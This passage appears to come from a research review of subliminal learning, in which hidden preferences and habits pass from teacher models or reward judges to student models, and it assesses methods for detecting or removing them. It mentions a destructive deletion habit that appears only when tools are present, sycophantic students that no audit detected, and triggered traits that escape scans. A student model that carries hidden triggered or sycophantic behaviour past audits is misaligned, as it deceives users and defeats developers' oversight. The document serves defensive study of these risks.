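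Preferences passed from teacher to student in all seven new tasks, but the strength of the effect varied. Lists of names strongly transmitted the preferences for all nine animals. With news summaries, students of the whale-loving teacher named whales almost every time, while students of the giraffe-loving teacher showed no effect. Some of the unfiltered data also contained clues to the teacher's preference. The lion-loving teacher's lists of names often included Lionel and Leo, and a filter based on GPT-4.1 rejected more than three quarters of those lists.

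For each task, the researchers estimated the trait's direction from the other nine students and subtracted it from the remaining one. In every case, some amount of subtraction removed the preference and preserved performance on the task. But choosing that amount required testing for the preference, so the developer would first have to work out what the trait was.

Subtracting the direction roughly five to eight times over made the model start mentioning the animal, even when asked unrelated questions or asked for its least favourite animal. Subtracting a direction more than once reverses it, so this result shows that the direction is related to the animal, but it doesn't show whether the student likes the animal.

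The paper gives no detection rate, only graphs of how behaviour changed as the researchers subtracted more, so it is unknown how often someone who had not been told the animal would identify it. The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and the paper reports no trial on such a teacher to show how often this misleads people.

A habit of deletion would be a harder test than an exaggerated love of whales, which shows up as the word "whale", because the habit might appear only when the student had tools. Egan and colleagues argue that missing a trait that passes inconsistently is mostly harmless, because students don't reliably acquire it, but this is less reassuring when a single destructive student can do damage. They did not test triggered habits, which may leave a much weaker trace on some tasks than on others.

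STIFLE also needs several trained students, so it cannot screen data before any training takes place. A developer could still use it before an expensive training run by training small trial students on different parts of the data.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, there may be no teacher text to examine. Besides the harsh and gentle judges described earlier, Kim and Choi tested judges that loved an animal. They compared each student with another whose judge loved a different animal, and measured whether their preferences moved apart in the expected direction.

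The researchers tested 48 combinations of six animal pairs, two small student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference (a system prompt or fine-tuning) and two kinds of list (invented words or numbers). They excluded two combinations because the student produced too few valid lists. They established transfer in 18 of the remaining 46, one of them only narrowly.

| Animals | Established with invented words | Established with numbers |
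|---|---|---|
| Elephant and tiger | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Jerboa and badger | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Otter and beaver | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shrew and cuttlefish | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Sloth and lemur | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Warbler and slug | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Each pair transferred in some settings but not in others. The other 28 combinations do not rule out transfer, because some had only eight pairs of students. The effects were also small, with a typical established shift changing the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%. The animals students named in their written answers changed in only two combinations.

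An auditor could in principle find patterns in the scores. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt made the judge favour either larger or smaller numbers. But the judges' preferences accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of their effect on the scores, so an auditor who looked at average scores would probably miss them. When Kim and Choi removed the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the students still changed as much overall. This method required a second judge with a known alternative preference, so it would not reveal an unsuspected trait.

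In six combinations, Kim and Choi also tried prompts that told the judge to hate the animal or merely said that the judge had read about it. The student still moved towards the animal in three of the six when the judge was told to hate it and in two when the judge had only read about it, compared with five when the judge loved it. As with the students of cat-hating teachers, part of what passed to the student was the subject rather than the attitude.

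Changing the judge's model may help. Kim and Choi found no established transfer in any combination when the judge came from a different model family, nor in 16 tests with larger judges. This suggests that an unrelated judge is safer, but some transfer may have gone undetected because such small effects are easy to miss.

### Scans of a finished student

Once a student exists, developers can examine what it learned, including the effects of chance during training that no check before training can predict. They may not need the transfer data, since the "weight lens" in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses only the student's weight changes and the base model. Madl released a tool, distill-lint, that automates the scan for unusually probable words and can remove most of a preference that depends on overlaps in the output matrix.

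These scans work best for traits with names. None of the four kinds of audit in the study detected Madl's sycophantic student models. A clean result from distill-lint is not evidence against a habit that appears only after a trigger.

Another approach compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow dataset leaves obvious traces of the dataset's subject in the activations, even on unrelated text. The traces were fainter when the researchers mixed in unrelated chat data or used fewer training examples. Experimental students usually train on a single kind of data, so these scans may look more effective on them than they would be on commercial students.

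A student can be scanned only after the developer has paid to train it, so the scan can't serve as a screen before training, but it can still stop a harmful student from reaching users. A developer could also scan a cheap trial student before the main run. A clean result would not guarantee that the next student was safe, because students trained the same way can differ as much as those in the deletion experiment.
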